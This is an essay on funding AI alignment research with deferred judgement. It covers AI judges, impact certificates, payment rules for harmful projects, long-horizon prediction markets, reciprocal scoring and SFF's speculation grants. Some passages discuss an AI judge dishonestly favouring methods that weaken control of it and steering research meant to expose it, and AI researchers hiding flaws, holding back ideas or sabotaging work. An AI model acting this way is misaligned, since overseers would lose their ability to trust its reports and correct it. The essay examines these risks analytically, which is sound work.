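An AI system could read all of it and rerun old experiments. Unlike Optimism's overworked judges, it might examine every project in a round at length. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, explored this kind of judge in *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions* (2025). His earlier post *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* (2024) suggests that standard packages of language models and supporting software could help settle subjective questions.

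The right model to judge a question in 2036 does not exist yet, so the organisers have to publish a rule now for choosing it. They could write, for example, "In January 2036, take the model from each of three developers that ranks highest on a named set of tests, give each the same instructions and $1,000 of computing, and use the median answer."

Forecasters who trust a better-informed judge can predict its opinion by giving their own honest estimate. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that a method is useful. The trader might expect a one in four chance that the judge will find strong evidence and say 90%, and a three in four chance that it will say 10%. The judge's average answer would then be 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. Any other average would mean that the trader already expected the evidence to point one way, and should have changed their own estimate. If traders think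 the judge will be biased, they will do better by adjusting their forecasts for that bias.

AI systems already settle questions about what happened, which are easier than questions about what a piece of research was worth. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions about real events and resolve them several months later. FutureSearch also found that agents struggle to establish that something did not happen, especially when the event is obscure. A judge of research often has to do this, for example to confirm that no company used a method or that no other team was about to publish the same idea.

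The alternative is to choose the model now and keep it. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, argues for locking a language model into the software that runs a market. Its main example is Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, on which people had traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition alleged fraud, so traders argued about which source should decide the bets. With a locked model, nobody can switch to a model that favors their side after a dispute begins, and traders can test the model before they bet.

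For alignment research, using a locked model would lose much of the benefit of waiting, because it would have to interpret the evidence of 2036 with the abilities of 2026. It would also be easy to game over ten years, since researchers could rewrite a paper until their own copy of the model gave it top marks. They could not do this with a model that does not exist yet, but a rule for choosing a future model can go wrong in other ways. The tests named in the rule may have disappeared by 2036, or developers may have trained their models to do well on them. The chosen model might also have to judge research by its developer's own staff.

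A single answer from a language model may depend on chance or on the wording of the question. Gooen's *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025) proposes sampling a model's judgements many times to measure and reduce this variation. Sampling can't remove a bias that all the answers share. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so, like historians taught from the same textbooks, they could agree on a wrong verdict.

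A locked model might be more useful for assessing how promising a project looked before its outcome was known. People who know the outcome cannot make themselves forget it, but a model whose training stopped in 2026 was never trained on it. In 2036 a funder could have an archived copy rate a project's promise on the evidence of 2026, and have a newer model or a human panel rate how useful the work had proved. The funder would have to keep later information from leaking in through the documents it showed the archived model. *Evaluating Forecasting is More Difficult than Other LLM Evaluations* warns that such leakage already makes tests of AI forecasters hard to trust.

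### Who would check the judge?

Manifund's co-founder takes the idea of an AI judge furthest in *What happened to impact markets?*, where he remarks that the final buyer of impact will probably be God, or "the aligned future ASI". An artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to work out which research from 2026 had mattered, and could presumably afford to pay for it. But people would have good reason to trust its verdict only if alignment had succeeded, and the verdict is supposed to establish whether a piece of research helped alignment succeed.

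A misaligned AI judge might praise the methods that had left it hardest to control. People could not detect this from the verdict if the research was too difficult for them to assess. The danger is greatest when the judge's verdicts also guide new funding, because a dishonest judge could then steer the research meant to expose it.

Circularity distorts the forecasts even if people consult the judge only when it is trustworthy. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and succeeds 90% of the time if easy and 20% if hard. A certain method would deserve a grade of 10 in the easy case, where simpler methods also work, and 90 in the hard case, so its expected grade is 50. But if the market refunds all bets unless a trustworthy AI exists to settle them, traders will care only about the futures in which alignment succeeds. Alignment is easy in 82% of those, so they will price the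 method at about 25. Hanson avoided this kind of distortion by choosing works for audit at random, but no organiser can arrange for a trustworthy superintelligence to appear at random.

The circularity is less of a problem for more modest judges. An AI doesn't need to share all human values to report accurately on who used a tool. It can show the documents it relied on, and people can check a sample of them. The judge doesn't have to be superintelligent either, because much of what graders lack in 2026 is results, which a human panel will be able to see in 2036. It would be sensible for AI systems to trace each project's influence and rerun its experiments, and for people to make the final ruling. A funder could use models from rival developers to check one another's reports for errors, though they might miss the same ones.

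An AI judge works well for a tool or a training method. It works less well for a conceptual argument that only the AI can follow, because people would have to take its word. Testing the judge on old scientific disputes would not help much, because it will have read how they ended. Disputes that people resolve after its training ends might be a better test, but success on those would not prove that it is honest about research affecting its own freedom.

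Some AI safety researchers have proposed offering deferred payment to AI systems themselves. An AI may soon do alignment work that people cannot yet check, and if it does not share its developers' goals, it may hold back its best ideas or hide flaws in its work. The developer could promise to re-examine the work once people have better tools and reward the AI if it was honest and useful, perhaps with computing time or with money for a purpose the AI chooses. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model and records of what it did, and a trustee might have to hold the money, since an AI cannot ordinarily own property. The AI would also need a reason to believe the promise, which is hard to provide when developers routinely give models false information in tests. A credible offer could influence an AI that expects people to be in charge when the payment is due, but it gives much less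 reason for honesty to one that thinks its sabotage could put it in charge instead.

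## What if only good outcomes are paid for?

If later judges find that a project did harm, investors lose only what they paid for the certificate, because it can't be worth less than zero. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was one of the buyers in the Impact Purchase, and a co-author who writes as Ofer argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that this limit on losses could lead investors to finance projects that everyone expects to do harm. They think Ryan Carey, who had sold part of the Melbourne group's impact, was probably the first to notice the problem.

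Suppose three projects each cost $1 million, and a retro funder will pay the full value of whatever good they do:

| Possible results | Expected value before costs | Most that investors would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million of good for certain | $4 million | $4 million |
| 50% chance of $10 million of good, otherwise nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50% chance of $10 million of good, otherwise $20 million of harm | −$5 million | $5 million |

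The third project is harmful in expectation, but its certificate sells for as much as the second project's and for more than the first's. The price would be the same if the possible harm were $2 billion. Traders who disapprove can't correct this by betting against the certificate. As Ofer points out about a similar case, $5 million is an accurate forecast of what the certificate will pay, so anyone who bets on a lower figure will lose money on average.

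### Why AI safety is a difficult case

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, as critics of RLHF argued. It can also draw attention to dangerous information or intensify competition between AI companies. A start-up can already raise money to build more capable AI, but it is hard to make money from a blog post that explains a major insight into how to build it. An impact market could make such posts profitable. Ofer expects nearly all alignment researchers to agree that such a post, if it turned out to matter a great deal, would have more than a 10% chance of being extremely harmful. One designer of funding mechanisms expected their own designs to make the alignment problem worse, because much AI progress consists of ideas and software that anyone can use, and markets for public goods are built to reward such work.

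People may still disagree about whether a project was good or bad long after it ends. Ofer's examples are the founding of OpenAI and of Anthropic. Such disagreements raise the price of a certificate, because the owner needs only one buyer. If four funders value a project at −$20 million, −$5 million, $1 million and $10 million, the average is −$3.5 million, but the owner can still sell to the fourth funder.

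Ofer goes further and claims that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Dawn Drescher, who was building an impact market with two colleagues, found this implausible for ordinary forum posts because she could usually think of few ways they might do harm. Drescher is probably right about most alignment papers. Ofer's argument is more worrying for a few large or irreversible projects, such as founding an AI company or publishing a way to make models much more capable.

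### Paying for the bet as well as the result

Drescher had already proposed a remedy called *attributed impact*, under which a retro funder pays the lower of a project's ex ante and ex post value. The third project had an ex ante value of −$5 million, so the funder would pay nothing even if it succeeded. Drescher compares running such a project to treating a mild headache with a drug that is 99% likely to kill the patient, which a doctor would be wrong to do even if the patient survived.

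Taken literally, this rule would also stop investors from backing good long shots. Suppose the earlier supervision method, with its one in ten chance of being worth $10 million, can't do any harm. After a success, the funder would pay at most the method's ex ante value of $1 million. Investors would then offer at most $100,000 at the start, a tenth of what the project is worth.

The funder could instead use the ex ante value as a test and pay the full $10 million to any successful project that passes. This works for the supervision method but overpays for projects that barely pass. If the third project risked $9 million of harm instead of $20 million, it would be worth $500,000 in expectation, but its certificate would still sell for $5 million. A better rule follows from the break-even price:

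payment after success = ex ante value ÷ probability of success

The funder would pay $10 million for the supervision method and $1 million for the project that barely passes. Expecting this, investors would offer $1 million for the first and $500,000 for the second at the start, which are the projects' true expected values. The funder would pay nothing for a project whose expected value was negative at the start.

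To use this rule, the funder has to go back to forecasting and estimate how likely success and harm were at the start. In *Impact Markets*, Alexander acknowledges this drawback but thinks it is probably easier to see whether a plan could do serious harm than whether it will work. Outcome bias would also lead the funder to overrate gambles that succeeded.

The economist Phil Trammell suggested running a prediction market on each project from the start, so funders could later look up what people had expected. Unlike the price of a certificate, such a forecast can be negative. If traders bet on a verdict that could range from $20 million of harm to $10 million of good, they would put the third project at −$5 million. The judge would have to be willing to announce a negative verdict, and the operator would have to pay out on it.

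### How sure must investors be of a refusal?

Refusing to pay for reckless projects that happen to succeed deters investors from backing them only if investors expect the refusal. Ofer estimates that the price of a harmful project's certificate would fall to a tenth of what it would otherwise be only if speculators saw less than a 10% chance that any relevant funder would judge the project to have been a good bet. In the example, the price would then be below $500,000, too little to cover the $1 million cost.

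This is harder when there are many possible buyers. If ten funders each have an independent 1% chance of paying, the chance that at least one will pay is just under 10%. With a hundred funders it is 63%, and the certificate is worth about $3.2 million. To bring the chance back to 10%, investors would have to be about 99.9% sure that each funder would refuse. Real funders influence one another, so the true chance of payment could be lower, but careful funders can't cancel out the effect of a careless one. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expect a simple rule, such as buying whatever impact you like, to spread more easily than one based on attributed impact.

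Drescher doubted that investors would risk much money on the chance that a careless funder might appear years later. She compared them to people who buy thousands of unused web addresses, but only when they are very cheap. Her reply is good when the likely buyers are known and have modest budgets, but weaker if investors hope for a buyer made rich by AI. Even a 1% chance that someone will pay $1 billion is worth $10 million, before discounting for the wait.

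### Keeping dangerous projects off the market

A market's operators can also refuse to list risky projects. In reply to the 2022 warning, Drescher's team said their market was an ordinary website, where they could hide or delete any certificate and "pull the plug at any time." They offered to put Ofer and Cotton-Barratt on a committee to screen projects, and decided not to run another contest that July.

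Drescher preferred certificates for specific pieces of work with a clear owner, such as papers. Ofer had warned that the founders of a failing project, who expect to earn nothing, may try something reckless that has a small chance of great success. Drescher answered that a certificate for handing out 1,000 vegan leaflets would not cover blowing up a slaughterhouse, and Ofer agreed that specific certificates seem to reduce the danger. But such certificates suit a single paper better than a research programme, whose direction may need to change as results come in.

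Someone could still open a rival market with no screening. One commenter expected traders to move to whichever market was most profitable, but changed their mind after another replied that certificates are worthless without charitable buyers, who would have little reason to follow the traders. That reply is convincing as long as those buyers insist on screening and agree on what is dangerous.

The people who run the market also need to be willing to use their powers. They might be reluctant to close it because that could make certificates investors had paid for worthless, and the founders might hope to sell certificates for their own work in creating the market. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance. Drescher's team said they would never enter a contest they were judging, and were open to staying out of others.

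Operators and critics may also disagree about which subjects are too risky. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially concerned about markets for risky work on existential threats. Less than a year later, Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, introduced a site that was open to anyone and meant especially for AI safety projects, which address one such threat.

### Making investors pay for harm

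If investors had to put down a deposit and lost it when a project did harm, they would take the harm into account. For the third project:

break-even price = 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × deposit

A deposit of more than $8 million would lower the price below the project's $1 million cost, so nobody would finance it. A deposit of $20 million, the full possible harm, would lower the price to the project's true expected value of −$5 million. But somebody would have to estimate the possible harm of every project in advance, and few investors in a small research project could spare $20 million, even if the chance of harm were only 1%.

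Insurance would get around this. The seller of a certificate would buy a policy that paid for any harm, as assessed afterwards by a trusted board. A fair premium for the third project would be 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million, which is twice what the certificate could raise. For a project with a 1% chance of the same harm, the premium would be $200,000. Insurers would do the forecasting, and the board would need to act only when a project seemed to have caused harm. Sellers would have to buy the policy before starting, because afterwards only those whose projects had failed would need it.

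Both remedies depend on a ruling that harm occurred, so it would be hard to collect from investors in a project like RLHF, where people disagree about whether the harm outweighed the good. Ofer also expects funders to avoid such rulings, because people dislike costing others money. No deposit or insurer could cover a catastrophe that kills millions. If everyone died, investors would lose their money anyway, so the threat of losing a deposit would not deter them any further. Deposits and insurance are therefore most useful for moderate, visible harm, which is not what worries Ofer and Cotton-Barratt most.

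### Is this any worse than business or ordinary grants?

Companies already work in a similar way. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose their investment but usually don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Several people made this comparison in reply to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt. One explained that without limited liability, anyone who started or backed a business would risk everything else they owned, so too few people would try new things. A forum user called A_donor argued that societies settled on limited liability because individuals are too cautious.

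The comparison shows that capped losses can be worth accepting, but companies face checks that certificate holders may not. Cotton-Barratt points out that a start-up's activities usually grow if they are good and stop if they are bad, and that people harmed by the start-up can sue it. Stopping a research project does little to limit harm from information that is already public.

A company also pays damages out of everything it owns, including the profits from its successes. Suppose an investor owns all the certificates for ten projects like the third one, and half of them succeed. The investor collects $50 million, even though the projects together do $50 million more harm than good. A company that ran all ten and had to pay for the harm would owe $100 million and go bankrupt. To make certificates work more like this, A_donor favoured letting a harmful project reduce what its backers could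 earn on their other certificates. Ofer objected, correctly, that investors would still risk only the money they had in the market, but the penalty would discourage regular investors from backing many reckless projects and profiting from the few that succeed.

Others replied that ordinary grants carry the same risk, since a single enthusiastic funder can pay for a project that everyone else considers harmful. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt accept this, but a grant-maker normally has to believe a project is worth trying. In an impact market, investors may finance a project that nobody thinks is a good idea, because they expect a later funder to pay if it happens to succeed. Drescher pointed out that long-running prizes have not routinely caused catastrophes, even though they also reward only success. This is some reassurance about prizes with a narrow goal, such as finding longitude at sea, but less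 reassurance about an open offer to buy anything that turns out to be good for the world.

The money in impact markets might otherwise have gone to grants, so doing better than ordinary investment may not be enough. One commenter argued that the markets should at least do that, because their final buyers want to do good. Ofer imagines funders setting aside $10 million to buy certificates five years later. Some projects that the funders would have judged worthwhile then get no grant, while investors finance other projects because they might succeed spectacularly. If grant-makers had turned down many of these other projects as dangerous, the change could do more harm than good.

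This is a problem for the order Alexander used in 2024, when he made grants first and then let investors consider the projects he had turned down. Investors may know better than he does whether a project will work, so the order makes sense for projects he rejected on those grounds. It is dangerous for projects he rejected because they might do harm, since investors have no financial reason to care about that. When a funder that uses this order rejects a project as potentially harmful, it should tell the applicants that it will not buy their certificates even if the project succeeds, and it should keep the project off any market it controls.

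## How long can a reward wait, and what if nobody is left to pay it?

Even when a project succeeds and does no harm, its investors have to wait for the payment and trust the funder to make it. The break-even price used so far ignores both problems. Including them gives:

value today = chance of success × chance the funder pays × payment ÷ (1 + r)^T

T is the wait in years, and r is the yearly return that investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a funder promises to pay $1 million in ten years if a supervision method succeeds. Investors give the method a 10% chance of success and the funder a 50% chance of paying if it does, and they could earn 15% a year elsewhere. The promise is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million ÷ 1.15^10, or about $12,400 today. That would fund about five weeks of work at the $10,000 a month that Christiano offered alignment researchers in 2017.

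Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $12,400 |
| The funder is certain to pay | $24,700 |
| The verdict comes after three years | $32,900 |
| Investors need only 3% a year | $37,200 |

Few people can afford to wait for a reward, and a researcher who needs money for rent can't, however large the reward is. An endowment, or a rich donor whose money would otherwise be in bonds, can accept a return of about 3%. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon may demand much more than 15%, because they hope for large profits from AI shares or doubt that money will matter in 2036. The investors who take alignment most seriously may therefore be among the least willing to wait.

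Patient buyers can take over from impatient ones. If an endowment that needs a 3% annual return buys the certificate after three years, an investor who needs 15% waits only three years. The promise is then worth about $26,700 at the start, more than twice as much as before.

### Why would a funder keep its promise?

By 2036 the research will be finished, and paying for it won't change the work. The funder gains from paying only if it wants to encourage more research. A funder that plans many more rounds has a good reason to pay, because investors will stop trusting it if it doesn't.

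This reason to pay disappears in the last round, which is a particular problem for alignment research. If the research succeeds, or if AI systems take over the work, the funder may no longer need human researchers or their investors. Payment would then depend on the funder's sense of obligation. A funder that also judges the research can hide a broken promise by saying the research turned out to be worth little.

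*Escrow* removes much of this risk. The funder gives the money to a third party at the start, and the third party pays it out when a separate judge rules. If the money earns 5% a year, $614,000 deposited in 2026 will grow to $1 million by 2036. If escrow raises investors' trust from 50% to 95%, the promise to our researcher is worth $23,500 instead of $12,400. But nobody can spend the deposit on other research in the meantime.

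A funder can reduce that cost by covering many projects with one deposit. If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of winning, enough money for three prizes will cover all the winners about 99% of the time, so the deposit can fall from $6.1 million to $1.8 million. But several alignment methods might all succeed or fail for the same reason, such as how future AI systems represent their goals, so a careful funder would hold more.

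An endowment is better suited to repeated rewards. About $1.6 million earning 5% a year could pay out $1 million every ten years indefinitely. The trustees have no planned last round and can't keep the money, though their successors may interpret the endowment's purpose differently.

A binding contract is cheaper for the funder than escrow because the funder keeps its money until the verdict. But a court can enforce the contract only if its terms are clear. "We will pay if three of these five people vote yes" is much easier to enforce than "we will pay if the work proves valuable". A contract also gives little protection if the funder goes bankrupt. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund was supporting work on impact markets when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and the fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised. For a ten-year reward, escrow with a named panel is probably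 the safest choice.

New fortunes from AI could make future buyers more credible. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* quotes an essay on the seven co-founders of Anthropic, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the valuation the essay used, the pledges were worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match them.

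These donors could afford to buy certificates, but they have pledged only to give money away, not to buy old research. They may prefer to fund new projects, as any funder might. Their wealth depends heavily on the share prices of AI companies, and they may have strong opinions about whether their own company's methods deserve the credit. A larger supply of ordinary grants would also leave fewer good researchers in need of investors. Until some of them sign contracts or put money in escrow, investors should raise their estimate of the chance of payment only slightly.

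### Why distant long shots look too likely

In a prediction market, winners collect money that other people have already put down, so they don't depend on a funder's goodwill. But traders can't use the money they put down until the market resolves. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) describes a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it has a 60% chance of paying $1. The trader expects to gain ten cents, whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would earn slightly more, with much less risk.

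The problem is worst for unlikely events, because betting against one means putting up nearly a dollar to win a few cents. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket offered bets on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, "yes" was soon trading at 3 cents. Anyone who wanted to win the $13,000 then available for betting "no" had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, report that "no" sold for around 96 cents for months. A trader who was sure Christ would not return would earn about 4% by buying "no", so the price didn't mean that anyone thought his return had a 4% chance.

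Gebele and Matthes treat a contract's price as the probability of payment multiplied by a discount for the delay. Among Polymarket contracts that were almost certain to pay, they found that those with longer waits tended to be cheaper. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern.

The effect could be very large over ten years. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of a good verdict in 2036, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 2036 is worth 68 cents to them now. They will pay at most 7 cents for "yes" and 61 cents for "no", and "no" costs that little only when "yes" costs at least 39 cents. At any price between 7 and 39 cents, nobody who knows the true chance has a reason to trade. The same calculation gives these ranges:

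| True chance | Price range, one-year wait | Price range, ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 5 cents | 1 to 33 cents |
| 10% | 10 to 13 cents | 7 to 39 cents |
| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 34 to 66 cents |
| 90% | 87 to 90 cents | 61 to 93 cents |

Prices of unlikely events have much more room to be too high than too low, and the reverse is true of likely events. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that real markets on distant events overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones. Markets on ambitious alignment research would mostly price long shots, so they would make many weak projects look promising.

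Paying interest on the stakes reduces the problem. Hanson's scheme similarly invests authors' fees until the historians make their judgements. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, each range in the table shrinks to a single price. Kalshi, another large prediction market, began paying interest on open bets in 2024, and Polymarket began paying 4% on some long-dated markets in 2025.

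These policies are too new for anyone to have measured their effect over long waits, so Maresca simulated markets with AI traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The small increase in error is encouraging, but a two-year simulation is weak evidence about real markets that last ten years.

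Some traders will want a better return than savings-account interest. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) estimates that a ten-year bet at one broker needs an advantage of about 20% to compete with ordinary investments, even though the broker pays interest. A market could hold the stakes in a share fund instead, as one commenter on the Polymarket post suggests. But if alignment is more likely to succeed in futures where share prices boom, the prices of contracts that pay in shares will overstate the chance of success.

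### Settling up before the verdict

A market could avoid the long wait by paying traders according to next year's price. Contracts bought in 2026 would pay the same question's 2027 price, those bought in 2027 would pay its 2028 price, and only the last set would depend on the panel in 2036. Traders who expect next year's price to be accurate do best by giving their honest estimate now.

Each trader would get their money back after a year, but errors could build up along the chain. In the table, one year before the verdict, the price of a method with a 1% chance of success can reach 5 cents without traders correcting it. If traders a year earlier expect that price, they may leave a price of 8 cents uncorrected, and over ten years the limit rises to the same 33 cents as before. The chain therefore needs interest on the stakes too.

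Next year's price may also depend on things unrelated to the research. In late October 2024, a bet that Kamala Harris would win Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents on Polymarket. On election day it cost about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted cash for other bets. Someone who bought in October and sold on election day could make five times their money, even though Harris had almost no chance of winning the state.

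Reciprocal scoring needs no verdict. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and paying each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

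Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million after serious modelling. Once each expects the others to give one of these answers, none gains by giving a different one. The researchers propose including at least one person who everyone knows will do the work, and they assume that anyone else who does it will reach the same answer. If that assumption fails, the forecasters' situation resembles the newspaper beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, where readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose.

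Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten short-term questions on subjects such as oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for matching the real outcomes, a second for matching a panel of proven forecasters, and a third at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. But Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the organisers scored the expert panel against real outcomes. The experiment therefore didn't test two groups that only predict each other.

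In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, but about 379,000 people died in 2020 and another 317,000 by late September 2021. The teams could therefore agree and still share a large error. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

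Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will probably find the same knowledge. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if an alignment paper is so obscure that each person has a 1% chance of understanding its importance, the chance that all 50 miss it is 61%. A forecaster who does understand it will then usually earn more by forecasting as if they didn't, which is a serious flaw in a scheme meant to find work that most experts overlook.

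*Self-resolving markets* try to solve this by letting later traders learn from earlier ones. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people give their estimates one at a time, and each can see all the earlier ones. After each estimate, there is a small chance that the market ends. The final estimate, f, then takes the place of the outcome:

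payment = b × [f × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))]

"Old" and "new" are the estimates before and after a person's turn, and b sets the size of the payments. In the earlier example, Ana had read an obscure paper and moved its price from 50% to 60%. With b at $100, she earns $6.07 if the final estimate is 70% and loses $2.04 if it is 50%.

Ana could try to mislead the people after her, but if enough of them bring their own evidence, her lie will hardly affect the final estimate. The last few people get a flat fee because too little new evidence follows theirs. If everyone repeats the opening estimate, nobody earns anything from the formula, so people earn less by lazily agreeing than by doing honest work.

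The proof that honesty is a stable strategy relies on strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how evidence bears on the question, and know that the others do too. Each person must also have useful evidence that is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets are truthful only if traders share these starting beliefs, which alignment researchers clearly don't. If Ana expects later traders to dismiss the paper's whole approach, she will earn more by predicting their scepticism than by reporting her own view.

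We have learned little from experiments with simpler self-resolving markets. In one that Lehmann reviews, people guessed the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a test on the rules. In another, with 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version for scientists, in which a random draw picks the winning side with a probability equal to the final price. Participants would share their evidence in a chat, which might help Ana persuade the sceptics, but the result would still depend only on what the group came to believe.

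Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using any of these methods, but points out that forecasters still do best by being honest when a real check is possible but not certain. A funder could therefore pay forecasters a small amount now for agreeing with a second group, and save most of the money for a random sample of works that a panel will judge in 2036. This would make the wait easier while limiting the reward for following the crowd.

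### When the outcome could be extinction

An impact certificate pays nothing if nobody survives to honour it. This matters for alignment research because one of its main aims is to prevent human extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of far more capable AI, and a supervision method would raise this to 82%. In 100 equally likely futures where developers use the method, people would have survived anyway in 80, they survive only because of the method in two, and everyone dies in the other 18.

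Survivors know that they are in one of the 82 futures where people live, but they can't tell which kind. If the method never causes a catastrophe itself, the chance that it made the difference is:

(82% − 80%) ÷ 82% = 2.4%

A funder willing to pay $1 billion for survival should therefore pay about $24 million for the method in the 82 futures where someone is left to pay. Because nobody can pay in the other 18, the average over all 100 futures is $20 million, which is what a two-point increase in the chance of survival is worth to the funder.

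Investors don't need extra compensation for those 18 futures, since their shares and bonds would be worthless in them too. A researcher choosing between a salary now and a reward later might need it, because they could enjoy the salary before a catastrophe.

Survivors can't read the 2.4% off the outcome. A useless method would also have ended in survival 80% of the time. They have to estimate how dangerous the situation was without the method, and the reward depends heavily on their answer. Suppose everyone agrees that the method removed a tenth of the risk, which is what raising survival from 80% to 82% means:

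| Chance of survival without the method | With the method | Chance it made the difference, given survival | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9.1% | $91 million |
| 80% | 82% | 2.4% | $24 million |
| 95% | 95.5% | 0.5% | $5 million |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.1% | $1 million |

Survivors would have some evidence, such as records of near misses and tests of what AI systems did when a safeguard failed. Their survival is also a reason to think the risk was lower. But hindsight bias could lead them to give this too much weight and decide they had never been in much danger. They would then pay far too little, and investors who expected this would offer less for alignment research.

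Forecasts made before the danger has passed would give survivors something to compare with their own impressions. Ordinary scoring is a poor way to get them, because it gives forecasters of human extinction a strong incentive to say the chance is zero. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay the adviser only after the quarter ends, a high estimate can bring a reward only if the firm fails, and then the firm can't pay it.

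Reciprocal scoring avoids this by paying forecasters straight away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using it to judge, among other things, how much different measures would reduce the risk. The result would depend heavily on whom the organisers invited. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and generalists, the latter chosen for their excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Past accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two sides did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.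 If a funder paid the specialists to predict the generalists' forecasts, the specialists would earn the most by reporting a lower risk than they believed.

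## Where has deferred judgement been used on alignment research?

People who already use deferred judgement on alignment research avoid most of the problems of long waits by getting a second opinion after only a few months or years. That opinion usually affects a grant-maker's budget or an author's reputation, and the researcher has already been paid.

### Larger budgets for good grant-makers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money in SFF's 2025 round went to work on AI. Because a full grant round takes months, SFF also offers a faster route, described in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. About 40 "speculators" each have a budget, typically $400,000, and can fund an applicant as little as a week after receiving a request. Their combined budget has grown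 from $4 million to about $20 million.

In the next full round, a panel rates these grants, and SFF refills each speculator's budget according to the ratings. SFF calls the pending refill an *impact future*. Speculators never own the money, so a good rating brings them influence but no profit. Researchers get their money at the start and keep it whatever the panel decides.

The panel members estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. SFF scales these estimates so that the most valuable dollar in the round counts as one "first dollar" and every other dollar counts as less. Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, the total he wants to put back into speculators' hands:

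refill = grant's value in first dollars × settlement budget ÷ total value of all speculation grants

In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 of it to the Beta Institute. The panel values her grant at 33,000 first dollars, and Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the total value of the speculation grants. Alice gets back $99,000, which raises her remaining budget from $150,000 to $249,000.

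Speculators compete for a fixed sum, as investors did in the 2023 impact market. If the panel had valued the other speculators' grants highly enough to double the total value, the same settlement budget would have given Alice only $49,500, shrinking her budget slightly even though her own grant was just as good.

SFF also subtracts the early grant from the amount the panel recommends. In 2025 speculators gave $70,000 to Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. The panel later recommended a total of $276,000, so SFF offered the remaining $206,000 as a match for outside donations.

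### Did the panels agree with the speculators?

The published totals suggest that they mostly did. The figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025):

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total the panel recommended | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |
| Part of that total that speculators had already paid | $3.99 million | $6.15 million |
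| Speculation grants beyond what the panel recommended | $0.85 million | $0.59 million |

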